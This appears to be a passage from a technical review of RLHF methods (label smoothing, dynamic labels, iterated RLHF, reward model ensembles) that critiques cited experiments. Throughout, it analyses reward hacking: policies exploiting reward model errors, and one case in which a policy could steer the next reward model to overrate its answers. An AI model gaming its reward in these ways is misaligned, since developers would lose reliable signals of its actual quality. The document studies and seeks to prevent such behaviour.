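| HelpSteer2, existing answers | 18.5% | 19.1% | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| UltraFeedback, existing answers | 22.5% | 21.1% | 13.3% | 11.4% |
| HelpSteer2, new answers | 40.9% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 34.4% |
| UltraFeedback, new answers | 44.2% | 45.0% | 38.4% | 39.5% |

Smoothing improved all four results with new answers and worsened three of the four with existing ones. A reward model had chosen the new pairs from opposite ends of its ranking, so their labels should have contained little random noise. If smoothing mainly compensated for wrong labels, it should have helped least with these pairs. The pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which smoothing mostly limits overconfidence, but differences of one or two points could also be due to chance.

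### Choosing the amount by vote

A developer can do better than constant smoothing by estimating how reliable each label is. Wang and colleagues did this by averaging the reward gap between the recorded winner and loser across the ten reward models described earlier, which they call the preference strength. When a user asked for a singer's home address, a refusal beat an answer that offered it, with a strength of 9.16. The strength was 0.0027 for two answers to a user who wanted help with a running routine, both of which only asked what the user wanted.

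Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by strength into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 to relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded labels much more often in the strongest groups than in the weakest. These agreement rates could serve as soft labels, although the researchers did not use them that way. The table shows what the reward model would have to learn under each choice of label.

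| | Strongest pairs | Pairs near zero | Weakest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's agreement with the recorded label | 95.6% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Ideal gap with hard labels | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Ideal gap with constant smoothing, e = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Ideal gap if the label equals the agreement rate | 3.1 | 0.2 | −1.6 |

Constant smoothing softens the clearest preferences too much and the rest far too little. The middle column also shows the danger of reversing every label with a negative strength. About half the recorded labels with strengths just below zero are right, so reversing them would do roughly as much harm as good.

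To see how pairs of different preference strength contribute, the researchers split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The two weakest tenths produced reward models that did worse than guessing on the validation set. The next two produced models that were right about half the time, and the remaining tenths were all useful. Reversing the labels in the two weakest tenths produced much better models, so these comparisons had contained information that the wrong labels obscured.

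The effect of soft labels varied with the strength of the preference. On the weakest tenth of pairs, softening the labels reduced the damage, as did reversing them. Soft labels had almost no effect on ambiguous pairs, those between the 30th and 40th percentiles. They helped considerably on the strongest tenth, where hard labels had caused overfitting. Nearly all the labels in that tenth were probably correct, so this is further evidence that smoothing can work by limiting overconfidence.

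Wang and colleagues combined these corrections with a margin m, which requires a larger reward gap d for pairs with a stronger preference. The usual form of this loss is −log σ(d − m). The formula printed in the paper subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, which is presumably a misprint, because the margin would then be a constant with no effect on training. With a hard label, a positive margin makes the loss push the gap wider than it would without one. At d = 3, the pull of the label is 0.05 without a margin and 0.50 with a margin of 3.

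A margin therefore counteracts smoothing on strong pairs, but the two can be combined. With a label of 1 − e, the ideal gap is m + log((1 − e)/e), which is finite and larger for stronger preferences. This may explain why soft labels and margins worked particularly well together on the strongest tenth.

The main experiment compared ordinary training with four alternatives: reversing suspect labels, adding margins, doing both, and adding margins while softening all labels with a negative strength. Ordinary training and margins alone reached the highest accuracy on the original validation labels. But on labels from GPT-4, and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the original labellers agreed, the accuracy of these two methods fluctuated widely during training, while the three methods that corrected labels were steadier and better overall. The original validation labels contain the same kinds of mistake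 as the training labels, so a reward model can score lower on them for learning the right preference. A developer who corrects training labels therefore also needs cleaner validation labels.

The corrected labels also made reinforcement learning more stable. When the researchers trained policies by PPO without a KL penalty, divergence from the initial policy rose sharply and erratically late in training with the ordinary and margin-only reward models, but grew steadily with the other three. Steadier divergence does not prove that the answers were better, so the researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the final answers on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests. All four alternatives clearly beat ordinary training on the harmful requests, with a smaller improvement on the ordinary ones. Margins alone also improved the answers, so correcting labels was not the only cause.

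A developer must train ten extra reward models before training the one that will be used. Their votes are also not fully independent, because all ten models learned from the same labels and differed only in the order of the data.

### Two ways to be misled by a rare comparison

The methods so far use other labels to judge each label. When a developer trains a policy directly on comparisons, the initial policy's preferences between answers are another source of information. Rashidinejad and Tian use these preferences to distinguish two kinds of failure, both caused by chance results for answers that were rarely compared.

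In Type I reward hacking, a bad answer wins a rare comparison by luck and the policy learns to give it, as in the three-option example. In Type II reward hacking, a good answer that the policy often gave before training loses a rare comparison by luck, and the policy stops giving it. IDS and pessimistic methods were designed with Type I in mind.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and several related methods suffer from both failures even when rewards and policy parameters are bounded. Their Type I example, like Zhu and colleagues' theorem, has only one comparison in N between the best option and a bad one. The bad option wins that comparison with a probability of at least 10%. When it does, the label pushes the bad option's parameter to its maximum, although the policy's three parameters must lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can be infinite. The trained policy then chooses the best option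 only 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the best permitted policy.

The KL penalty does not prevent this. Once the other two parameters are fixed, the only term in the DPO objective that involves the bad option is log σ(β × (θ₃ − c)), where θ₃ is the option's parameter, β is the strength of the penalty and c is a constant. This term rises with θ₃ for every positive β, so changing β does not move the maximum. In the Type II example, the initial policy is already the best permitted one, and training lowers the expected reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%.

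POWER, their remedy for Type I, trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. In practice, this means dividing each answer's log-probability by its length and adding a term that makes the chosen answers more likely. In the Type I example, the best option is chosen hundreds of times and the bad one only once, so the added term favours the best option. With 1,001 comparisons, any weight above about 0.005 on this term recovers the best permitted policy. But POWER does not solve the Type II example, where it still falls more than 0.2 short.

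### Labels that stop rare comparisons from moving the policy

For Type II, Rashidinejad and Tian change the labels during training. They work backwards from the training dynamics to find the label that would leave the policy's current preference unchanged.

Suppose that a wins a share μ of its comparisons with b, with μ above 1/2. Let l be the label on the recorded winner, starting at 1, and let p be the model's current probability that a beats b. A comparison that a won has the label l in favour of a, and one that b won has the label 1 − l. The average label in favour of a is therefore

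ȳ = μl + (1 − μ)(1 − l).

Training moves the gap d between a and b at the rate s(ȳ − p), where s is again the step size multiplied by the pair's share of the data. Setting this rate to zero and solving for l gives the stationary label:

l̄ = (p − (1 − μ)) / (2μ − 1).

With μ = 0.73, the stationary label is 1 if the model predicts 0.73, and 0.5 if it predicts 0.5. Each step moves l a fraction γ of the way towards l̄. As in IDS, the labels should move more slowly than the gaps of common pairs and faster than those of rare pairs.

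Theorem 2 applies to values of γ between two limits. If a pair makes up a small enough share of the data, its gap always stays within a chosen small amount of its initial value. If the pair is common enough, the squared difference between p and μ is below exp(−csT) after training for a time T, where p₀ is the initial prediction and c is the smaller of p₀(1 − p₀) and μ(1 − μ).

The first half follows from the earlier calculation of where IDS comes to rest. Substituting l̄ into the formula for ȳ shows that the average label moves a fraction γ towards p at every step, as it does in IDS, so

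d − d₀ = (s/γ) × (μ − ȳ),

where d₀ is the initial gap. Since μ and ȳ both lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never move by more than s/γ.

The second half cannot hold for arbitrarily long training. The same equation shows that training settles when p + (γ/s)(d − d₀) = μ, so the prediction stays slightly closer to its starting point than the data justify. With μ = 0.73, a starting prediction of 0.5 and labels that move about as fast as the theorem allows, the prediction settles at about 0.59, and its squared error is above the stated bound once sT exceeds about 20. The proof wrongly extends an inequality that holds for short training to all longer times. With slower labels the remaining error is small, so the method keeps its basic behaviour, but longer training doesn't remove the error.

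### The same rule as IDS, from a different start

These equations also govern IDS as Zhu and colleagues wrote it, with γ in place of β. The first half of Theorem 2 therefore proves what they argued only informally, that rare pairs stay where they began.

Rashidinejad and Tian write that earlier label updates, including IDS, do not guarantee that rarely compared answers stay close to the initial model. That is true of the simplified equations in the IDS paper, in which rewards slowly drift towards being equal. For the algorithm itself, the important difference is the starting point. The IDS analysis starts with equal rewards, so a rare pair ends up with nearly equal rewards, whereas a policy starts with preferences that the dynamic labels preserve.

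Suppose the initial policy gives a good answer a 90% chance of beating a worse one, but the good answer loses their only comparison. The table shows each method's final probability if the labels change much faster than this pair's gap.

| Method | Final chance that the good answer wins |
|---|---|
| Hard label | 0% |
| Constant smoothing, e = 0.1 | 10% |
| IDS, starting from equal rewards | about 50% |
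| Dynamic labels, starting from the initial policy | about 90% |

In the experiments, the two methods are closer still. Most answers appear in only one pair, so Rashidinejad and Tian estimate μ by the recorded label, which makes it 1. The stationary label then reduces to p, and the update becomes (1 − γ)l + γp, exactly the rule that IDS uses. Their version, POWER-DL, updates labels throughout the training of a policy, whereas IDS updates a reward model's labels after each epoch. (The paper's pseudocode starts every label at 0, which would begin by training on reversed preferences. The derivation and the theorem start at 1.)

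The comparison between POWER and POWER-DL is therefore the closest thing to an independent test of the IDS label rule. POWER is POWER-DL with γ = 0, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels. The table uses the same four set-ups as before.

| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2, fixed labels | AlpacaEval 2, dynamic labels | Arena-Hard, fixed labels | Arena-Hard, dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
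| HelpSteer2, existing answers | 29.6% | 31.5% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| UltraFeedback, existing answers | 23.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| HelpSteer2, new answers | 43.5% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 34.8% |
| UltraFeedback, new answers | 46.9% | 49.0% | 38.0% | 41.5% |

Dynamic labels improved all eight results, by 2.7 percentage points on average. Constant smoothing was less consistent, improving five of eight, but the comparison is indirect because the two methods started from different losses. POWER-DL also has one more setting to tune, which gives it an advantage if the researchers chose that setting by its benchmark results. The improvement is evidence for labels that depend on the model, but it is modest. On HelpSteer2 with existing answers, dynamic labels account for only 2 of the 13 points by which POWER-DL beat DPO.

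The benchmarks also do not show directly whether dynamic labels prevent Type II reward hacking. Tests of abilities the initial model already had are more relevant. On school mathematics problems, POWER-DL maintained the initial model's results or improved them by up to 7 points, while some other methods, such as SimPO, made them significantly worse in certain set-ups. That comparison tests POWER-DL as a whole, so the dynamic labels may not be the cause of the difference.

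### Targets from a teacher model

Another approach takes the soft targets from a separate reward model. Fisch and colleagues, who proved that DPO can widen implicit reward gaps without limit, proposed this kind of distillation as a remedy. They train an ordinary reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy to minimise the squared difference between that model's reward gap on each pair and the policy's implicit one.

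If the teacher's gap is 1.4, for example, the soft label is 0.80, so training stops widening the policy's gap once it reaches 1.4. IPO has a similar loss but uses the same target for every pair, as constant smoothing does. With a teacher, each pair has its own target, and the developer can also train on pairs that no labeller has compared.

Distillation passes errors in these targets on to the policy, such as an extreme score the teacher has given to a rarely compared answer. Fisch and colleagues therefore also train the policy against a family of reward models.

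A teacher model can also set how much each comparison counts. Rashidinejad and Tian describe a method based on geometric averaging that weights comparisons by the size of the preference gap, as scored by a separate, fixed reward model. Near-ties then affect the policy less than clear preferences. This resembles the second version of IDS, which weighted comparisons by the model's confidence, but because this teacher is fixed, the model being trained doesn't change the weights of its own training data.

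### When softer labels do harm

Methods that reverse labels can remove real disagreement as if it were error. Suppose that 70 of 100 labellers prefer answer a to answer b, and that the reward models have learned this correctly. The 30 labels in favour of b then have a negative preference strength. If a developer reverses them all, answer a wins every comparison, and the reward gap that fits the data becomes infinite. Constant smoothing with e = 0.1 would only lower answer a's share from 70% to 66%.

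Softening a suspect label is safer than reversing it because it keeps some of the minority's view in the data. Losing that view is most serious when the minority is right, such as when a few expert labellers reject a fluent answer because they notice a mistake in it. A vote among reward models that have learned the majority's preference would mark the experts' labels as errors.

A vote also does not protect against a bias that the models share. Reward models trained on the same data tend to share a bias towards long answers, so they can all contradict a labeller who rightly preferred a short one. Their agreement shows little more than that a result does not depend on the order of the training data. A teacher model trained on the same comparisons has the same weakness.

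Dynamic labels depend on the initial policy being right about rare cases. If the policy repeats a common misconception and only a few comparisons correct it, the method treats those corrections as noise and keeps the misconception.

Constant smoothing never reverses a labeller's choice, but it can understate preferences that should be strong. With e = 0.1, the label for the singer's address is the same as if one labeller in ten preferred that the model give it out. The ideal gap is then 2.2, the same as for two nearly identical questions about running, and an answer that gives the address could make up that gap by scoring well for its length or tone.

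## Collecting new comparisons from the current policy

Data smoothing reuses old comparisons, so it adds no evidence about kinds of answers that nobody has compared. Iterated RLHF collects that evidence by having people compare new answers from the current policy. The developer then retrains the reward model with the results, trains another policy against it and repeats the cycle.

The earlier example about answer length shows why collecting new comparisons can work where smoothing cannot. The reward model had learned that longer answers are always better, although true reward peaked at 200 words, and softer labels could not reveal the mistake. Once the policy starts to write longer answers, people can compare a 200-word answer with a 400-word one. They prefer the shorter answer 98% of the time, but the reward model gives it only a 2% chance of being preferred. Even a handful of these comparisons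 contradicts the rule that longer is better.

New comparisons help only if the policy still gives varied answers. In the three-option example, option 3 had an undeservedly high reward after winning its only comparison with option 1. Suppose the resulting policy chooses option 3 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. If the developer samples both answers independently, 9% of the new pairs will match option 3 against option 1. A thousand comparisons then include about 90 such pairs, and option 3 wins about 24 of them, which is enough evidence to correct its reward. But if the policy chooses option 3 99.99% of the time, a thousand comparisons include only 0.1 such pairs on average. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also warns that reward model errors can accumulate and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse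 alternatives.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week. The researchers had found that reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. In each round they used their best policy to collect comparisons, added these to the existing data and trained new reward models and policies. They called this "online" training, although they trained new models each time instead of updating the old ones. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, they deployed several snapshots from different stages of training at once.

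The best evidence from this work is a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies, which used the same training settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons were mostly of answers from early models without RLHF. The second's were divided equally among those early answers, answers that an earlier reward model had selected from several samples, and answers from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and the improvement must have come from the choice of answers to compare. The experiment does not separate the effect of the RLHF answers from that of the selected ones.

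Comparisons between better answers are also harder to predict. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out comparisons from the early models, 70% of those with selected answers and 67% of those from RLHF policies. A developer who tests each new reward model only on the latest comparisons could therefore see accuracy fall each round while the policies improve.

What labellers are asked also matters. In conversations designed to provoke harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful answer. The data showed what to avoid but contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and further rounds with the same instructions would not have filled that gap.

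According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta also collected new comparisons in roughly weekly rounds for Llama 2 and kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training mixture throughout.

### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured over-optimisation from round to round. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the human labellers. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each round, the researchers collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a reward model and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for every set-up except one, which had four seeds, and tested the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

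They varied three parts of the procedure.

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | latest round only, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | pooling was best |
| Reward given to the policy | latest reward model, or a combination of all of them | little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Starting point of each new policy | original policy, previous policy, or a point between earlier ones | the original policy was safest |

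In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the policy's divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy kept a positive gold reward even at large divergences, whichever comparisons their reward models were trained on. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Most methods gained little after the third round.

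Pooling also gave the reward model more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round against 1,000 for each of the other two options. Wolf and colleagues attribute pooling's advantage to the size of the dataset. Comparing the first round with a fourth round that used only the latest data shows the effect of fresh answers alone. Both reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons, yet the later one was much harder to exploit. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would show how much of the benefit of pooling depends on collecting the data in stages.

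The reward models were trained for five epochs, a setting taken from the ensemble experiments described earlier. The first round had only 1,000 comparisons, so the models may well have overfitted, which could explain part of the initial collapse. Pooling would also reduce overfitting, because a larger dataset is harder to memorise. Repeating the first round with one epoch, or with smoothed labels, would show how much room is left for new comparisons to improve the results.

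Continuing from the previous policy was risky. Policies trained this way over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, which left reinforcement learning with less to work with. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues set the starting weights for each round to

(1 − η) × (previous starting weights) + η × (previous final weights),

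where η lies between 0 and 1. This improved steadily on average, but could not rescue the runs that had over-optimised most. Restarting from the original policy avoids inheriting such damage, at the cost of discarding whatever the previous policy had learned. The compromise worked better with the larger reward model, so it may become more attractive at scale.

Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every design. Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the learned and gold rewards to the same mean and variance, then compared their full distributions. In every round, the mismatch shrank as the policy's answers became more like those in the latest data, then grew again as the policy moved beyond that data. New comparisons therefore extend the region where the reward model is reliable, but a policy optimised for long enough can still leave that region.

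The same thing can happen in a deployed product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeatedly training a chatbot to be engaging. In early rounds, the share of comparisons in which human judges preferred the chatbot to GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. With version 12, the win rate according to a reward model trained on user traffic rose above 70%, but user engagement fell. The developers now also monitor a reward model trained on internal traffic, and treat a large disagreement between the two models, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning.

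### Alignment collapse

Iterated RLHF is not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on answers from a policy optimised against it produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is known to converge quickly to a stable reward model when, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition, because a slight change in the scores may give a completely different answer the highest score.

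Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, also object that standard training ignores that the policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns. They argue that the policy can then exploit the reward model's errors and produce data that reinforce them, a feedback loop they call alignment collapse.

Their analysis treats training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Let θ be the policy's weights and φ*(θ) the weights of a reward model fully trained on that policy's answers. If J is the policy's objective, meaning its average learned reward minus the KL penalty, then the policy's score after the reward model has responded is J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, the gradient of this score has two parts:

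(total gradient) = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The product that follows it is the parameter-steering term: how the policy's answers change the reward model, multiplied by how that change affects the policy's score. At φ*, the slope of the reward model's loss L is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to θ gives

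dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × (∂²L/∂φ∂θ).

This step requires the loss to have a single, well-defined minimum, which large neural networks generally lack.

Gauthier and colleagues show that following the total gradient is equivalent to ordinary training with an adjusted reward. Each answer gets its learned reward plus a correction for how training on that answer would change the average learned reward. Computing the correction exactly is impractical, so they consider only the effect of an answer on its own score. If the reward model learns true rewards directly by minimising squared error, the correction becomes

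−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the learned reward, U is the true reward and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training changes the score. Suppose that answer *a* has a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of 2, while *b* has 4 for both, and that ‖∇r‖² is 1. Ordinary training favours *a*. Adding half the correction lowers *a* to 3.5 and leaves *b* at 4, so the policy now favours *b*.

The correction requires the true reward, which the developer lacks. The researchers therefore estimate it from the change in an answer's score between two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score, the answer was probably overrated and may still be. They call the general approach foresighted policy optimisation and also derive a version for pairwise comparisons.

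The exact objective is still the learned reward, measured after retraining, so a policy could increase it by giving answers that lead the next reward model to score its other answers higher, whether or not they deserve it. The simplified correction removes most of this incentive because it depends only on an answer's own score. But when the true reward is available, the correction also subtracts a known error, so it is not surprising that it works.

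### The experiments on alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea in a ten-dimensional space with a single best point. The reward model was a small neural network trained on a sliding window of 50 examples. Standard training moved towards the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected version, which used the true reward, reached it. In further tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model made standard training much better.

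The length example shows why the reward model's capacity matters. Suppose the reward model can only multiply length by a constant. Trained on answers of 50 to 150 words, it learns that longer is better. Retrained only on answers of 400 to 500 words, it learns that shorter is better, and the next policy writes as little as possible. This reward model cannot learn that answers should have about 200 words, however many comparisons it is trained on. A reward model that can represent a reward peaking at some length could learn this from the pooled data.

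In the language-model experiment, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight answers and learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. A frozen model of the same size supplied the preferences. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the answers that the final policies gave to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

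| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated correction, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using true preferences, against estimated correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

In practice, a developer can use only the estimated correction, and the evidence for it is weak. The one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.029, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The correction based on true preferences did much better, but it used the source of the labels when selecting among the eight answers, and standard training did not have that information.

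The set-up also made collapse more likely, because only the final layer of the reward model was trainable, which limited how well it could adapt to new answers. The win rates compare the three policies only with one another, so they do not show whether standard training made the policy worse than the original model.

These results conflict less with those of Wolf and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Wolf and colleagues found the least over-optimisation when they pooled all the comparisons and restarted the policy each round. In the ten-dimensional experiment, by contrast, the reward model soon discarded old examples and the policy continued from its previous position. Pooling comparisons, restarting the policy and using a large enough reward model are therefore the obvious precautions to take before adding a new term to the objective.

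### Updating the reward model during policy training

A developer can also update the reward model while the policy trains, so that the policy changes less between updates. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems, where a program can label answers reliably. For each problem, they took an answer that the program had marked correct and used a language model to turn it into a wrong one. They trained the reward model on these pairs at every step. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

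| Reward used for training | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while its accuracy fell. Updating the reward model prevented this, although the reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% throughout. The updates must have corrected errors that hardly affected the benchmark score, as one would expect if policies exploit rare or unfamiliar answers. However, the updated reward model was only about half a point better than the checking program that labelled its data, and most tasks that need RLHF have no such program.

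Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, on tasks where no program can check the answers. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a separate reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labellers. They compared this method with collecting all the data from the original policy, and with retraining from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons. Both methods that collected fresh data produced better policies than the one that used only data from the original policy.

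Their best method also chose which answers to compare. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the outcome of every possible pair. The method selected for labelling the pair on which these predictions varied most. For a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a sentence about drinking water, for example, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was two ways of saying "positive". With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method produced a policy that matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers.

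Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods eventually collapse. The policy update raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is the answer's predicted chance of winning its comparison. They prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate by adding a small positive constant, which slightly favours every sampled answer.

They also predict a thousandfold reduction in the comparisons needed once their method has a million, but this extrapolates two fitted curves far beyond the data. If the achievable reward grows as slowly with data as Aouad and colleagues found, a large reduction in comparisons can correspond to only a modest improvement in the policy. The same simulator labelled the data and judged the policies, so the experiment could not detect whether the policies exploited the simulator's errors.

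### Adapting without new labels

Several methods try to keep the reward model up to date without the cost of new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give old comparisons more weight if the current policy is still likely to write both answers. The weight is

w = [π(a) × π(b)] / [π₀(a) × π₀(b)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ the original one. The chance that a labeller prefers *a* to *b* is the same whichever policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the ratio. With enough data, training on the weighted comparisons finds the reward model that best fits the current policy's answers. Ordinary training may not do so even with unlimited data, because a reward model that cannot represent preferences exactly must compromise, and it will compromise in favour of the original policy's answers.

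Three rounds of policy training with this method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summarisation policy from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. But the weights may not account for most of this gain. They vary so much that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times less likely keeps about 98.6% of its weight. After each round, the researchers also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while adding the reweighted reward model brought it to 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Reweighting also cannot add comparisons that are missing from the data.

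*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes an answer. The method, R2M, updates only the scoring layer and a small module that reads these states. At each step, it treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt as the winner and loser of a comparison. The table shows the results with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that credits each answer with its score minus the average score of the others.

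| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, Llama 3 8B | Summarisation win rate, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own choices | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Training the reward model on its own choices adds no information about people's preferences, and doing so without the hidden states helped little on one task and hurt on the other. R2M shares this weakness with iterative data smoothing, though it turns the model's predictions into hard labels instead of soft ones. The hidden states seem to add something useful, since in the Llama experiment the reward model's accuracy on held-out, GPT-4-labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. But no humans judge the new answers, so a bias shared by the policy and the reward model could persist.

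*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) likewise adapts a reward model trained on old preferences to the latest policy's answers during PPO. It reports faster improvement in true reward and better results on a separate evaluation set.

### The cost compared with smoothing

Each round of iterated RLHF requires new labels. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 per round in their experiments, and commercial projects use far more. Iterative data smoothing needs no new labels, only extra epochs of reward model training, so it may be the only one of the two methods available to a developer with a fixed public dataset and no labellers.

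The difference in cost is smaller if a developer has yet to collect the data. Anthropic's controlled experiment used the same number of comparisons in both arms, so spreading a fixed budget over several rounds improved the policy without any extra labels. Iterating does add delay and computing time, because the labellers must wait for each new policy. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours per run on a single A100 GPU, with a policy of only 410 million parameters. No published experiment appears to compare smoothing with iterated RLHF on the same label budget.

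A developer could combine the two methods, since smoothing addresses noise in the labels and new comparisons address gaps in the data. But careless smoothing could erase the corrections that the new labels provide. For example, a labeller might reject an answer that the old reward model strongly overrated, and an epoch of further training might raise the predicted probability of that choice to only 10%. At β = 0.7, smoothing would then lower the label from 1 to 0.37, which again favours the overrated answer. Retraining the reward model from its original starting point each round, as Bai and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues did, reduces this risk because the old scores do not carry over. A developer could also smooth only the old comparisons and leave the new labels unchanged.

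## Remedies that leave the preference data unchanged

Smoothing rewrites existing labels, and iterated RLHF collects new ones. Other remedies leave the comparisons unchanged and modify the reward, the reward model's training or the policy's optimisation. Like smoothing, they need no extra labels, so smoothing is worth adopting only if it works better than they do or improves results when combined with them. No published experiment seems to compare any of them with iterative data smoothing (IDS), though a few include constant label smoothing.

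### Scoring answers with several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining five scores: the mean, the minimum, and

(mean of the scores) − c × (variance of the scores),

where c sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose the five models score one answer 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another 1.8. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.8. But its minimum is only 1, and its variance is 4, so with c = 0.5 the third rule gives it a reward of 0. Both cautious rules therefore prefer the second answer.

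The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. With best-of-n sampling at n = 12,500, all three ensembles beat the average single reward model, by about 30% in gold reward with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels reversed. The two cautious rules did not over-optimise in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Some of the single models had passed their peak by n = 12,500, so the gains would be smaller against single models stopped at their best n.

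Under PPO, the cautious ensembles alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) ended it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The ensembles still helped with the largest reward models and with more data.

Ensembles work best against errors that differ from model to model. In the earlier example of rare, unfamiliar answers with a true reward of −1, the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 3, so it would score 4.8% of these answers above 4. If five models made independent errors of this size, all five would score only about one in 4 million of these answers above 4. But if half the variance of the errors were common to all five models, they would all score about one in 700 above 4.

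A wrong label is one source of shared error, because all five models learned from the same comparisons. In the three-option example, option 3 wins its only comparison, so every member would rank it first with enough training. Training each member on a random resample of the data could help. A resample of the same size leaves out any given comparison about 37% of the time, so at least one of five members would miss the bad label about 90% of the time, and the label would then not affect the minimum. The researchers instead trained every member on all the data, since training on less raises the validation loss. IDS could correct such a label within each member, so it would combine well with an ensemble. But if all the members moved their labels towards a shared average prediction, they would also agree more, and their disagreement would be a weaker warning.

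### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members of a reward model ensemble differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, and reinforcement learning widened their disagreements.

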